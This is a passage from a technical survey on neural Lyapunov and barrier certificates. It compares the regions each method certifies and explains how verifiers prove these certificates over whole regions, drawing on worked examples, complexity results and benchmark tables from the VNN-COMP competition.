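| Cart-pole (4) | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 | formal proof |
| PVTOL, a simplified aircraft (6) | 50 | 19,100 | 383 | 2.7 | no counterexample found |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 45 | 6,640,000 | about 149,000 | 7.3 | no counterexample found |

The ratio of 150,000 in the last row needs some discounting. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues have no formal proof of the large region, only a strong search that found no violation, while the earlier methods were built to end in a proof. Volume also exaggerates differences in high dimensions, since a region 7.3 times as wide in six directions has about 150,000 times the volume. The cart-pole comparison is formal, but CT-BaB succeeded there in only one run out of five, so the 0.93 is a single result. The earlier methods also treat time in discrete steps and train their own controllers,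 so the ratios compare whole pipelines. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables, Li and colleagues report a region where no earlier method gave one, but counterexamples kept turning up after long CEGIS training, and their evidence is a million simulated trajectories that all converged.

Even with these caveats, the proven regions are 2.3 to 330 times as large by volume as those from earlier neural methods, on systems of two to four variables.

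Against hand-derived certificates the evidence is thinner. Chang, Roohi and Gao reported much larger regions than both LQR and sum-of-squares methods. Wei and co-authors reran the comparison with LQR and with Chang's method on two systems with disturbances, and measured the share of the state box that each certificate covers:

| System (two state variables) | LQR, quadratic | Chang and co-authors | Wei and co-authors |
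|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 23% | 29% | 72–75% |
| Unicycle following a path | 51% | 44% | 62–64% |

On the pendulum, the new method covers a region about three times as large as the quadratic function does. On the unicycle it covers only about a quarter more, and the quadratic function covers more than the earlier neural method. A neural certificate is therefore not always larger than a hand-derived one, and the difference depends on how nonlinear the system is and how well the training went. The largest ratios compare one neural method with another, and neither table includes a sum-of-squares method, so the results don't show how a carefully tuned polynomial would do on the same systems.

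### Where a formula is still better

For a stable linear system, a neural certificate can't cover more states than a quadratic Lyapunov function, which is valid on the entire state space. A quadratic is also better very close to the target of most nonlinear systems, where the linear approximation is accurate and neural certificates leave a small region uncertified.

The Ahmadi-Krstic-Parrilo system is the standard example of the limits of polynomials:

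$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2.$$

The system converges to zero from every starting state, yet no polynomial Lyapunov function proves this. While $x_2$ is above 1, $x_1$ grows, and by the time $x_2$ has fallen to 1 it has grown by a factor of $e^{x_2(0)-1}/x_2(0)$, which is about 810 when $x_2(0)=10$. A Lyapunov function for the whole plane must be larger at the start than at this peak. The peak grows exponentially with the starting value of $x_2$, so no polynomial can meet this condition for every starting state.

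Yarbrough and colleagues use the system to motivate neural certificates, and train a ReLU network for it on the square from −10 to 10. They show an early candidate with eight neurons, which divides the square into sixteen pieces and violates the conditions in ten of them, and the CEGIS loop trains on from there. But the system does have a short Lyapunov function, which Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo themselves gave:

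$$V=\ln(1+x_1^2)+x_2^2,\qquad \dot V=-\frac{x_1^2+2x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^2+x_1^2(1-x_2)^2}{1+x_1^2}.$$

Every term in the numerator is a square or a product of squares, so $V$ falls everywhere except at the target. This proof covers the whole plane, while checking a network on a square region proves nothing about the states outside that region. The example therefore shows a limitation of polynomials, not of formulas in general.

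Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write a formula for a Lyapunov function. They made the training data by choosing a Lyapunov function first and then constructing a system that it fits. The transformer did better than existing solvers on polynomial systems, and it also found Lyapunov functions for non-polynomial systems, where sum-of-squares methods don't directly apply. A wrong answer does little harm, because the output is a short expression that algebra software can check. But the approach suits systems with short equations, and a closed loop that includes a neural controller has very long ones.

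## How is a trained certificate checked over a whole region?

Li and colleagues state the verifier's task in a standard form, which is to prove that $F(x)>0$ for every $x$ in a box $B$. The function $F$ is built from the certificate, the controller and the dynamics, and the box gives a range for each state variable. Verifiers use boxes because the largest and smallest values of a simple operation over a box are easy to compute. The envelope is rarely a box, so the condition needs some rewriting first.

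### From the envelope to a box

Let the envelope be the set of states in $B$ where $V(x)<\rho$. The verifier must prove the earlier either-or condition, that at every state in $B$, either $V$ falls or $V(x)\ge\rho$. It can cut $B$ into smaller boxes, and a box passes if one of the two alternatives holds throughout it.

For a system that moves in steps, from $x$ to $g(x)$, the full condition that Li and colleagues give is

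$$\Big(V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\in B\Big)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho,\qquad\text{for all } x\in B,$$

with $\kappa$ a small positive constant. The proof that this suffices is short. Take any state in the envelope. Its $V$ is below $\rho$, so the second alternative is false and the first must hold. The next state therefore lies in $B$, and its $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)V(x)$, which is still below $\rho$. So the next state is in the envelope too, and the argument repeats. With $\kappa=0.1$, $V$ is down to about half a percent of its starting value after 50 steps.

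The requirement that $g(x)$ stay in $B$ is easy to overlook. Suppose $B$ is the set of states whose position $p$ and speed $v$ are both between −1 and 1, and a step lasts 0.1. At $p=0.95$ and $v=0.8$, the next position is 1.03. If the controller brakes to $v=0.64$ during the step, then $V=p^2+2v^2$ falls from 2.18 to 1.88. The decrease condition holds, but the state has left $B$, and the conditions were not checked outside it.

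In continuous time, a state can't jump out of the box, but it can drift through the edge. Li and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the velocity must not point outwards wherever $V$ is within the proposed level on the edge of the box. This condition allows the envelope to reach the edge. If $V$ exceeds the level along the whole edge, the condition holds automatically.

Barrier certificates are checked the same way. For a control barrier function, the check must show that at every $x$ in the region, either $h(x)<0$ or the best available control satisfies the barrier inequality.

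### A proof in nine boxes

The running example, $\dot x=-x+x^3$ with $V=|x|$, is small enough to verify by hand. For an interval $[a,b]$ of positive states, the crude limit already used for training on boxes is

$$\dot V(x)\le -a+b^3\qquad\text{for all } x\in[a,b].$$

If this limit is negative, $V$ falls everywhere in the interval. If it is positive, we have learned nothing, and we cut the interval in half and try again. This is branch-and-bound. Starting from 0.1 to 0.9, it goes as follows:

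| Interval | Upper limit on $\dot V$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | +0.629 | split at 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | +0.025 | split at 0.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.073 | passes |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.175 | passes |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.229 | split at 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.157 | passes |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.029 | split at 0.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.188 | passes |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | −0.071 | passes |

After nine evaluations, five intervals cover the whole range, and $V$ falls at every state in it. The negative side follows by symmetry. The intervals leave no gaps, unlike the ten test points, which missed the violation at 1.02.

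The either-or condition lets the verifier work in a box larger than the envelope. With the level $\rho=0.9$ and a box that extends to 1.04, the interval from 0.92 to 1.04 fails the decrease test, with a limit of +0.205, but still satisfies the condition because $V$ is at least 0.92 there, which is above $\rho$. An interval that straddles the level must pass the decrease test. The interval from 0.88 to 0.94 does, with a limit of −0.049.

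Proving a level closer to the true edge takes more work. On 0.1 to 0.99, the same procedure needs fifteen evaluations and ends with eight pieces, the last of them 0.014 wide. On the range up to exactly 1 it never ends, because the upper bound it computes on any interval $[a,1]$ is $1-a$, which is positive however close $a$ is to 1. The claim is true (the region of attraction is $|x|<1$), but it leaves no margin for an approximate bound, so in practice the proved level sits slightly inside the true one.

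A real verifier adds faster checks to this loop. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN typically begins with a gradient search for a state that violates the condition, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a single bound for the entire box, and splits the box only if that bound is inconclusive. It keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes, where they are easier to find. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown".

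### The hole at the target

The table starts at 0.1 because no interval that touches 0 passes. The upper limit for $[0,b]$ is $b^3$, so halving the interval divides the limit by eight but leaves it positive. Better arithmetic wouldn't help, because $\dot V$ is exactly zero at the target. Any correct upper limit over a box that includes the target is therefore at least zero, and the test requires a limit below zero.

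Li and colleagues deal with this in continuous time by using two levels, $c_1<c_2$. The verifier proves that $V$ falls wherever it lies between them, so every trajectory from the larger set ends up in the smaller one. The five intervals above do this for $c_1=0.1$ and $c_2=0.9$. They even give a deadline: $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.071 in every interval, so the journey from 0.9 to 0.1 takes at most 11.3 units of time. (It really takes about 3.0, because the limits are crude.)

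The smaller set needs a separate argument. Here, dividing by $x$ gives $\dot V/V=-(1-x^2)$, which is below −0.98 everywhere in that set. A general network has no such factor to cancel, but the linear approximation of the dynamics near the target often provides the argument. Otherwise the set stays unchecked, and the aim is to keep it small. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a region of radius $10^{-6}$, compared with roughly $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ for two tools that rely on the solver dReal.

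### Asking a general solver

The SMT solvers from the counterexample loop search the envelope for a state where $V$ does not fall, and for polynomial formulas their answer can be exact. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, name the solver Z3, which uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This technique divides the state space into finitely many cells so that every polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign throughout a cell. Testing one point in each cell is then enough for a proof. In the running example, $-x+x^3$ changes sign only at −1, 0 and 1, so its value of −0.375 at $x=0.5$ proves that it is negative on the whole open interval from 0 to 1. The proof holds right up to both ends of the interval, where branch-and-bound cannot reach a conclusion. But the number of cells grows extremely fast with the number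 of variables, and the method cannot handle a sine in the dynamics or a tanh in the network.

dReal accepts those functions. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which is a proof, or "δ-satisfiable", where δ is an error tolerance that the user sets. The second answer only means that some state comes within δ of violating the condition. Take the running example on 0.1 to 0.9998 with δ = 0.001. $V$ falls everywhere in this range, but at the right-hand end its rate is only −0.0004, which is within the tolerance. This is how dReal comes to return the false counterexamples mentioned earlier, although its proofs, as Ren and colleagues note, remain valid.

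Wei and colleagues say dReal is slow partly because it uses only ranges of values, much as the limit $-a+b^3$ does, with no information about slopes, and because it runs only on CPUs. A larger network also slows the solver, because the formula contains every neuron.

### Turning switches into whole numbers

A ReLU neuron is a switch, and integer optimisation handles switches well. Let $z$ be the neuron's input, known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, and let $y=\max(0,z)$ be its output. Introduce a variable $s$ that can only be 0 or 1. Then four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

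$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,s,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-s).$$

The inequalities force $y=z$ when $s=1$ and $y=0$ when $s=0$. If everything else in the condition is linear, a mixed-integer solver can find the largest violation anywhere in the region. If that violation is zero or less, the certificate is proved for the whole region. Otherwise, the solver returns the worst counterexample.

Everything else has to be linear, so the user would have to replace the $x^3$ in the running example with straight segments and account for the error. Li and colleagues restrict these encodings to fairly shallow networks of ReLU type. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* raises a different objection, which applies to the SMT approaches as well. Both kinds of check usually test whether one fixed controller respects the barrier. A control barrier function only guarantees that *some*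 control works at each state, so a check may fail because of the chosen controller rather than the barrier function.

### Lines instead of ranges

The nine-box proof did unnecessary work because it bounded the two terms of $\dot V$ separately, evaluating $-x$ at the left end of the interval and $x^3$ at the right end, although $x$ cannot be at both ends at once. *Linear bound propagation* avoids this by using linear functions of $x$ as bounds throughout the calculation, instead of constants.

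For positive $x$ the curve $x^3$ bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. On 0.1 to 0.9 that line is $0.91x-0.09$. Adding the other term gives

$$\dot V(x)=-x+x^3\ \le\ -0.09x-0.09\qquad\text{for all } x\in[0.1,0.9].$$

The right-hand side is at most −0.099, so one interval is enough, whereas ranges needed nine. This example favors lines because the line is exact at the ends of the interval, where $\dot V$ is largest. But lines also have a general advantage that holds for networks, because halving an interval roughly halves the overshoot of a range but divides the gap between a curve and a line by about four. When the interval shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.5–0.6, the largest gap between $x^3$ and its line drops from 0.018 to 0.004.

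Each ReLU neuron also gets two lines. If its input $z$ can be either positive or negative, with $l<0<u$, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. (The upper line is what remains of the mixed-integer encoding if $s$ may be a fraction.) The lower line's slope is free, so a program can tune it to get the tightest result. If the input can only be positive, or only negative, the neuron is already linear and loses nothing.

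The program then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. For the two-neuron network $V=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on the interval from −1 to 1, the upper lines are $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Their sum is 1, so $V\le1$, which is the exact maximum. Using only each neuron's range would give 1 for each neuron and 2 for the sum. In a deeper network, the program repeats the substitution layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the state, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

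Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for this pass to that of a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes together, so a verifier can split boxes many times. To choose which side of a box to cut, alpha-beta-CROWN multiplies the length of each side by the slope of the bound in that direction and cuts the side with the largest product. This usually works better than cutting the longest side.

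Wei and colleagues also use curvature. They build the network for $V$ so that its slopes stay within a fixed limit, and from that they derive limits on its second and third derivatives. A higher-order expansion around the centre of a box then gives tighter bounds, but the constraint on the slopes makes the network less expressive.

### Bounding the slopes of a network

In continuous time, the decrease condition contains $\nabla V\cdot f$, so the verifier needs bounds on the network's gradient as well as its output. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer, and each factor depends on the state. Li and colleagues add the steps of this calculation to the formula being checked, so that ordinary bound propagation covers them too.

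The difficulty is the products, since the product of two lines is not a line. The standard remedy, from a 1976 paper by Garth McCormick, begins with a simple observation. If $p$ is at least $p_-$ and $q$ is at least $q_-$, then $(p-p_-)(q-q_-)\ge0$. Multiplying this out gives

$$pq\ \ge\ q_-\,p+p_-\,q-p_-q_-,$$

which is linear in $p$ and $q$. The other combinations of limits give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. For $p=x$ and $q=1-x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the upper bounds are $x$ and $1-x$. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, and the even average is 0.5. The true maximum of the product is 0.25, and ranges alone would give 1.

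In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) apply this layer by layer to get lines above and below every slope. They bound the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a guaranteed limit on its error, and again use McCormick's bounds to combine the slope and dynamics bounds. The result is one linear inequality for each region of states. If it holds, so does the control barrier condition. By using the opposite line for each term, they can also show that some state in the region breaks the condition, which proves that the barrier is invalid.

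Their regions are triangles, or the equivalent in more dimensions, and they split each inconclusive region at its longest edge. They argue that cuts parallel to the axes are less effective because the barrier condition mixes several state variables. The mesh is finest where the barrier or its condition is close to zero, for the same reason that the intervals near 0.99 had to be narrow. When they ran dReal on the same trained networks, it finished two of four benchmarks and was more than 300 times slower than their method on those two.

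### One linear piece at a time

All the methods so far approximate the network. A verifier can avoid this for a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. Within each piece, every neuron stays either on or off, so the output is a linear function with a constant gradient. The verifier can list the pieces and check each one separately.

Positivity can then be checked by evaluating $V$ at the finitely many corners of the pieces, because a linear function on a bounded piece with flat sides takes its smallest value at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues also conclude that if $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, the target must be a corner, because a linear function has no isolated minimum in the middle of a piece. They build this into the network by fixing the offsets of its first layer at zero, which makes all of that layer's kinks pass through the target.

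The program Hyperlyve finds the pieces by starting in one and crossing each of its sides into the neighbouring piece. Each crossing switches a neuron on or off. The pieces of a deep network form a tree, since each layer subdivides the pieces of the layer before it. Different branches never overlap, so separate processors can work on them without coordination.

The gradient $w$ is constant on each piece, so the decrease condition there is $w\cdot f(x)<0$ and only the dynamics $f$ still need bounding. In the first version of Hyperlyve, Yarbrough and colleagues did this with an optimiser that samples states, and its answer was guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The current version uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound instead. The pieces usually lie at an angle to the axes, so a box that contains one can be much larger than the piece. Hyperlyve therefore tightens the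 bound with a small linear program that includes the sides of the piece as constraints, and splits only if that fails.

We only need to check a barrier on the pieces that the surface $h=0$ passes through. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* finds them by covering the state space with small cubes and discarding every cube in which the barrier cannot be zero. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead follow the surface from piece to piece. They test each piece with a condition that is quick to check and sufficient but not necessary, and solve the exact problem only where that test fails. To reduce the number of pieces to visit, they also train with a loss that groups the training states near the surface into clusters and penalises differences between the on/off patterns within a cluster. An on/off pattern has no useful gradient, so they replace each switch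 with a steep S-shaped curve.

### What is the slope at a kink?

$V$ has no gradient at the kinks where its flat pieces meet, but this does little harm for a Lyapunov function. Because the dynamics are continuous, a bound that is strictly negative on every piece, including its boundary, also holds at the kinks for the gradient of each piece that meets there. $V$ therefore decreases whichever piece the state moves into.

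Barriers are more delicate, because the surface $h=0$ can have a sharp corner. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* gives an example with $h(x)=1-|x_1|-|x_2|$, whose safe set is a diamond, and the dynamics

$$\dot x_1=x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1+5x_2,$$

with no limit on the control $u$. Away from the kinks, $u$ always changes $h$ at a rate of plus or minus one per unit of control, so some value of $u$ satisfies the barrier condition at every state where $h$ has a slope. A check that ignores the kinks passes this barrier. Now consider the top corner, $(0,1)$. Just to its right, keeping $h$ from falling requires $u\le-5$. Just to its left, it requires $u\ge5$. No control does both, and in fact $x_2$ grows at a rate of 5 at the corner whatever the control. The system leaves the diamond. The kinks occupy no area at all, so a random sample of states would almost never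 contain one.

Some verifiers define the slope of ReLU at zero by decree, as a step from 0 to 1, and apply the usual theorem. Ren and colleagues object that the theorem requires a continuously differentiable function, and that choosing a value for a missing slope doesn't make the function differentiable. Their replacement is an exact condition for a system whose controller is fixed. Under a mild assumption on the shape of the set, $\{h\ge0\}$ is invariant if and only if

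$$w_i\cdot f(x)\ge0\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ with } h(x)=0 \text{ in piece } i,$$

for every piece that the surface runs through or along. Pieces that the surface touches only at a corner don't count. The condition includes the sides of each piece, so at a kink the velocity has to satisfy the inequalities of all the relevant pieces that meet there. The dispute is therefore mainly about justification, at least when the controller is fixed and continuous. A method whose bounds cover the slopes on both sides of a kink checks what the theorem asks for, even if the reason it gives is wrong.

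The check should require all the inequalities at a corner, because a velocity that is safe at the corner itself can be unsafe at boundary states nearby. Take $h(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, whose safe set is the plane without its lower-left quadrant, and suppose the velocity near the corner $(0,0)$ is $(1,-1)$. A state exactly at the corner moves right and stays safe. The piece with gradient $(0,1)$ still fails the test because $x_2$ is falling, and this failure is correct because a system starting at the nearby boundary state $(-0.01,0)$ immediately enters the unsafe quadrant.

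The 2023 condition in *Exact Verification* is also exact, but it requires checking combinations of pieces to determine whether the velocity at each corner leads safely into at least one adjoining piece. If ten pieces meet at a point, Ren and colleagues count 1,023 combinations, compared with at most ten separate checks in their method. The 2023 condition also contains strict inequalities, which standard optimisers can't handle. Relaxing them keeps the proofs valid, but a failed test then doesn't show that the barrier is invalid. Of the 24 trained barriers in Ren and colleagues' experiments, their method proved 17 and refuted seven, while the older one proved five and was inconclusive on the other 19.

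The newer method finds the pieces by following the surface from a starting point, so it reaches only one connected part. It also needs a fixed controller, so the 2023 condition is still the relevant one for a control barrier function, where the control has not been fixed.

### Is the problem hard in principle?

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a piecewise-linear neural Lyapunov function is *co-NP-complete*, both for positivity and for the decrease condition. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here that proof is a single state that breaks the condition, which anyone can check by plugging it in. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

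For the decrease condition, the proof starts from a problem that Murty and Kabadi had shown to be hard: given a quadratic function $G$ and a region with flat sides, decide whether $G$ reaches zero or more somewhere in the region. Write $G$ as a sum of $n$ terms, $G=g_1+\dots+g_n$. Choose a ReLU network that has the given region as one of its pieces, with gradient $(1,1,\dots,1)$ there. Then choose the dynamics $\dot x_i=g_i(x)$. On that piece,

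$$\dot V=\nabla V\cdot f=g_1(x)+\dots+g_n(x)=G(x).$$

A program that can decide whether $V$ decreases on this piece can therefore decide the question about $G$, so the first problem is at least as hard as the second. The written proof covers one piece in detail and the others only briefly. A full construction would have to ensure that the other pieces don't determine the answer by themselves.

In this argument, the difficulty comes entirely from the dynamics, since $V$ is linear on the piece. For positivity, it comes from the network, because the check is easy once all the corners are known, but finding them is hard. Even counting the pieces of a network with one hidden layer is a notoriously hard type of problem.

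The result applies to every method above and to any future one. Unless P equals NP, no verifier can settle all such certificates in time polynomial in their size, so a verifier that is always right must sometimes take very long or give up. Yarbrough and colleagues call Hyperlyve complete, but their proof assumes that branch-and-bound can run without a limit.

The theorem is about the worst case, not how long a typical check takes. Forty neurons have about a trillion on/off patterns, but if they are in a single layer and the system has two state variables, at most 821 of those patterns can occur, because 40 straight lines can't cut a plane into more pieces. With six state variables the maximum is about 4.6 million. So for a fixed number of state variables, the maximum grows only polynomially with the size of the layer, and the number of variables is the more serious obstacle.

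The worst-case hardness theorem covers arbitrary networks, but someone who needs a certificate can train another one if the first is too hard to check. Zhang and colleagues' penalty on differing on/off patterns uses this freedom, as does training on guaranteed bounds. Both steer training towards certificates with short proofs, though neither can ensure that such a certificate exists for a given system.

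## How large a system can be certified?

Researchers have proved neural certificates for a robot arm with four state variables, an epidemic model with ten, and a power-grid model with 13,659. The proof for the arm took the longest. So the number of state variables is a poor measure of difficulty on its own, and network size and the complexity of the dynamics also have to be considered.

### Boxes times time per box

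The time a branch-and-bound proof takes is roughly the number of boxes multiplied by the time per box. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If five boxes per axis are enough, a system with four variables needs 625 boxes and one with ten needs about 9.8 million. A larger network mostly increases the time per box, because the program has to compute bounds through more weights. Complicated dynamics increase both, because longer formulas take longer to bound and their looser bounds force more splitting.

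Vertovec and colleagues give enough detail to separate these effects. They trained barriers for six systems with two to four state variables and checked them on a consumer graphics card from 2016. The last column gives dReal's times on the same networks.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time, bound propagation | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
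| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The four networks with two layers of 64 neurons took between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds per region, although the number of regions varied by a factor of 2,000. The largest network has about fifteen times as many weights and took about 16 milliseconds per region. Time per region therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, though this is based on only one large network.

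The last row is almost certainly the cart-pole, the only one of the six systems with four state variables. It took 36 minutes. At its speed, the 9.8 million boxes of a ten-variable system would take about two hours, which is manageable. But five boxes per axis is optimistic. Three million regions in four dimensions correspond to about 42 per axis, and the same resolution in ten dimensions would take more than 300,000 years. (This is crude, because the program refines its mesh only where it has to.)

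Verification can still work when a network is large or has many inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions about image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and up to 19 convolutional layers, with at most 100 seconds for each question. Each question concerns small changes to a single image, so many neurons can't switch on or off and the bounds stay tight. A safety certificate has to hold over the whole state space, and one benchmark's proposers say this sets their benchmark apart from most of the others in the competition.

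### From two state variables to ten

In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with three other tools: FOSSIL; LyZNet, a Python tool that trains on Zubov's equation and checks with dReal; and Li and colleagues' two-stage method, which uses alpha-beta-CROWN. Each run had a limit of one hour on a 64-core processor, and Li and colleagues' method also had a data-centre GPU. The controllers were fixed, so each tool only had to find a Lyapunov function and prove it valid. The table gives average total times in seconds.

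| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi-Krstic-Parrilo, both variables within ±10 | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| The same, with $x_1$ within ±100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system, in a non-chaotic setting | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | no usable certificate | 3,194 |
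| Epidemic on a network | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | – | 7.0 |
| Epidemic on a network | 5 | 112 | – | – | 10 |
| Epidemic on a network | 7 | 642 | – | – | 13 |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | timeout | – | – | 77 |

A dash means that Yarbrough and colleagues did not run the tool, either because it had already timed out on a smaller version of the problem or because it could not handle a target in the corner of the domain. FOSSIL succeeded in only four of five runs on the seven-variable epidemic model.

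Yarbrough and colleagues tested each tool at the network sizes used in its own original paper, so Hyperlyve's networks had 8 to 24 neurons per layer, while Li and colleagues' had 40 or 64. Smaller networks are quicker to check, so some of Hyperlyve's lead may come from their size. A separate test removes this difference by giving the same finished certificate to several verifiers. Hyperlyve and Vibecheck took similar times on the two-variable and three-variable systems, and Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system. On the robot arm and the epidemic models with seven to ten variables, both Vibecheck and alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time, while Hyperlyve finished the arm in 143 seconds and each epidemic model in just over three seconds.

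LyZNet and Li and colleagues' method certify a region of attraction that they discover, whereas FOSSIL and Hyperlyve prove the Lyapunov conditions on a box that the user supplies. A proof on a box guarantees convergence only from the largest level set of $V$ that fits inside it. Yarbrough and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that the box usually gives a much larger certified volume, and the published comparison does not give the size of that level set. For example, the point $(1,10)$ lies in both Ahmadi-Krstic-Parrilo boxes, but on the trajectory that starts there, $x_1$ climbs to about 810, where nobody has checked $V$.

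### Why four variables took longer than ten

The robot arm has two joints, so its state consists of two angles and two speeds, each within ±0.39 (22.5 degrees for the angles). Its controller has four layers of 64 tanh neurons. The equations of motion contain the inverse of a matrix that depends on the elbow angle, as well as products of speeds with sines and with each other.

Hyperlyve checked the arm's final certificate at about 21 linear pieces per second. For the Lorenz system, whose only nonlinear terms are products of two variables, the rate was over 900 per second. In another test, Hyperlyve listed all 6.37 million linear pieces of an eight-input network with two layers of 256 neurons in 940 seconds, or nearly 6,800 per second, while two competing tools hit the one-hour limit. Because that test involved no dynamics or stability proof, its speed suggests that nearly all the checking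 time on the arm went into bounding the dynamics and the controller.

Even so, the final check took only 143 of the 3,194 seconds. Training and the earlier rounds of the counterexample loop took the rest. An early candidate violated the conditions in 545 pieces, and all three verifiers found a violation within three seconds. A later candidate violated them in only one piece. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds, alpha-beta-CROWN needed 53 minutes, and Vibecheck ran out of time. Nearly valid certificates take longer to reject, and a counterexample loop produces more of them as it approaches a valid one.

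The epidemic model is much easier than its ten variables suggest. Let $x_i$ be the infected fraction of the population at node $i$ of a network. Infections spread to node $i$ from its neighbours at a combined rate $s_i(x)$, a weighted sum of their infected fractions, and node $i$ recovers at a rate $d_i$:

$$\dot x_i=-d_i\,x_i+(1-x_i)\,s_i(x).$$

Without the term $-x_i\,s_i(x)$ this is a linear system, $\dot x=Mx$, in which no off-diagonal entry of $M$ is negative. If this linear system is stable, a standard theorem provides positive weights $c_i$ for which every entry of $c^\top M$ is negative. Then $V=c^\top x$ satisfies

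$$\dot V=c^\top Mx-\sum_i c_i\,x_i\,s_i(x)<0$$

for every infected state, because no $x_i$ is negative. So a single weighted sum is a Lyapunov function on the whole domain for ten nodes or ten thousand. Hyperlyve did not use this shortcut, but it was searching for a function of a kind that includes a very simple solution, and its final network for ten nodes had just 107 linear pieces. I would not expect the same tool to handle a ten-variable robot.

 

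### What the verification competition measures

The annual competition for neural network verifiers runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Two of its 2026 benchmarks concern certificates like those in this section.

The task in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark is to prove that a neural controller stabilises a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The benchmark simplifies the problem in two ways. First, the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which designed it, replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which removes every sine and cosine. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and extending it to the original equations would require a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two. Second, each problem covers only a randomly chosen ring of states,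 $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. Certifying an envelope would require rings that join up without gaps and a separate proof for the area around the target.

The other benchmark, cersyve, draws on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It provides a first-draft certificate and a fine-tuned one for each task, with the dynamics and the controller already built into a single network. Ladner and colleagues list results for 12 questions, six with a valid certificate and six with an invalid one:

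| Tool | Valid certificates proved | Invalid certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| SuperSimple, SobolBox, n2v | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve tools refuted every invalid certificate in the cersyve benchmark, but only three proved every valid one. Since those three got full marks, cersyve can no longer distinguish the best verifiers. We can also learn little from it about larger systems, because none of its tasks has more than six variables.

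A tool with a high score can still give wrong results. NeuralSAT answered all 12 cersyve questions correctly, but across the main track the judges counted 94 of its results as incorrect or missing a counterexample. The competition winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, had one such result.

### Systems that preserve order

Some systems have a structure that makes most of the boxes unnecessary. A system that steps from $x$ to $f(x)$ is *monotone* if, whenever every variable in $x$ is at most as large as its counterpart in $y$, the same holds for $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. For instance, more cars on a motorway now never lead to fewer cars later.

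The running example can be turned into a large monotone system. Take $n$ copies of it in a ring, let each copy push its neighbour slightly, and advance time in steps of 0.1:

$$x_i^+=0.9\,x_i+0.1\,x_i^3+0.01\,x_{i+1}.$$

Every term grows with the variables, so the system is monotone. Suppose it starts in the cube where all variables lie between 0 and 0.9, and a state is unsafe if any variable reaches 1. From the corner where every variable equals 0.9, one step leads to 0.8919 everywhere. No state in the cube exceeds that corner in any variable, so no variable exceeds 0.8919 after one step. Zero maps to zero, so no variable becomes negative. One simulated step therefore proves that the cube is invariant, whether $n$ is 10 or 10,000.

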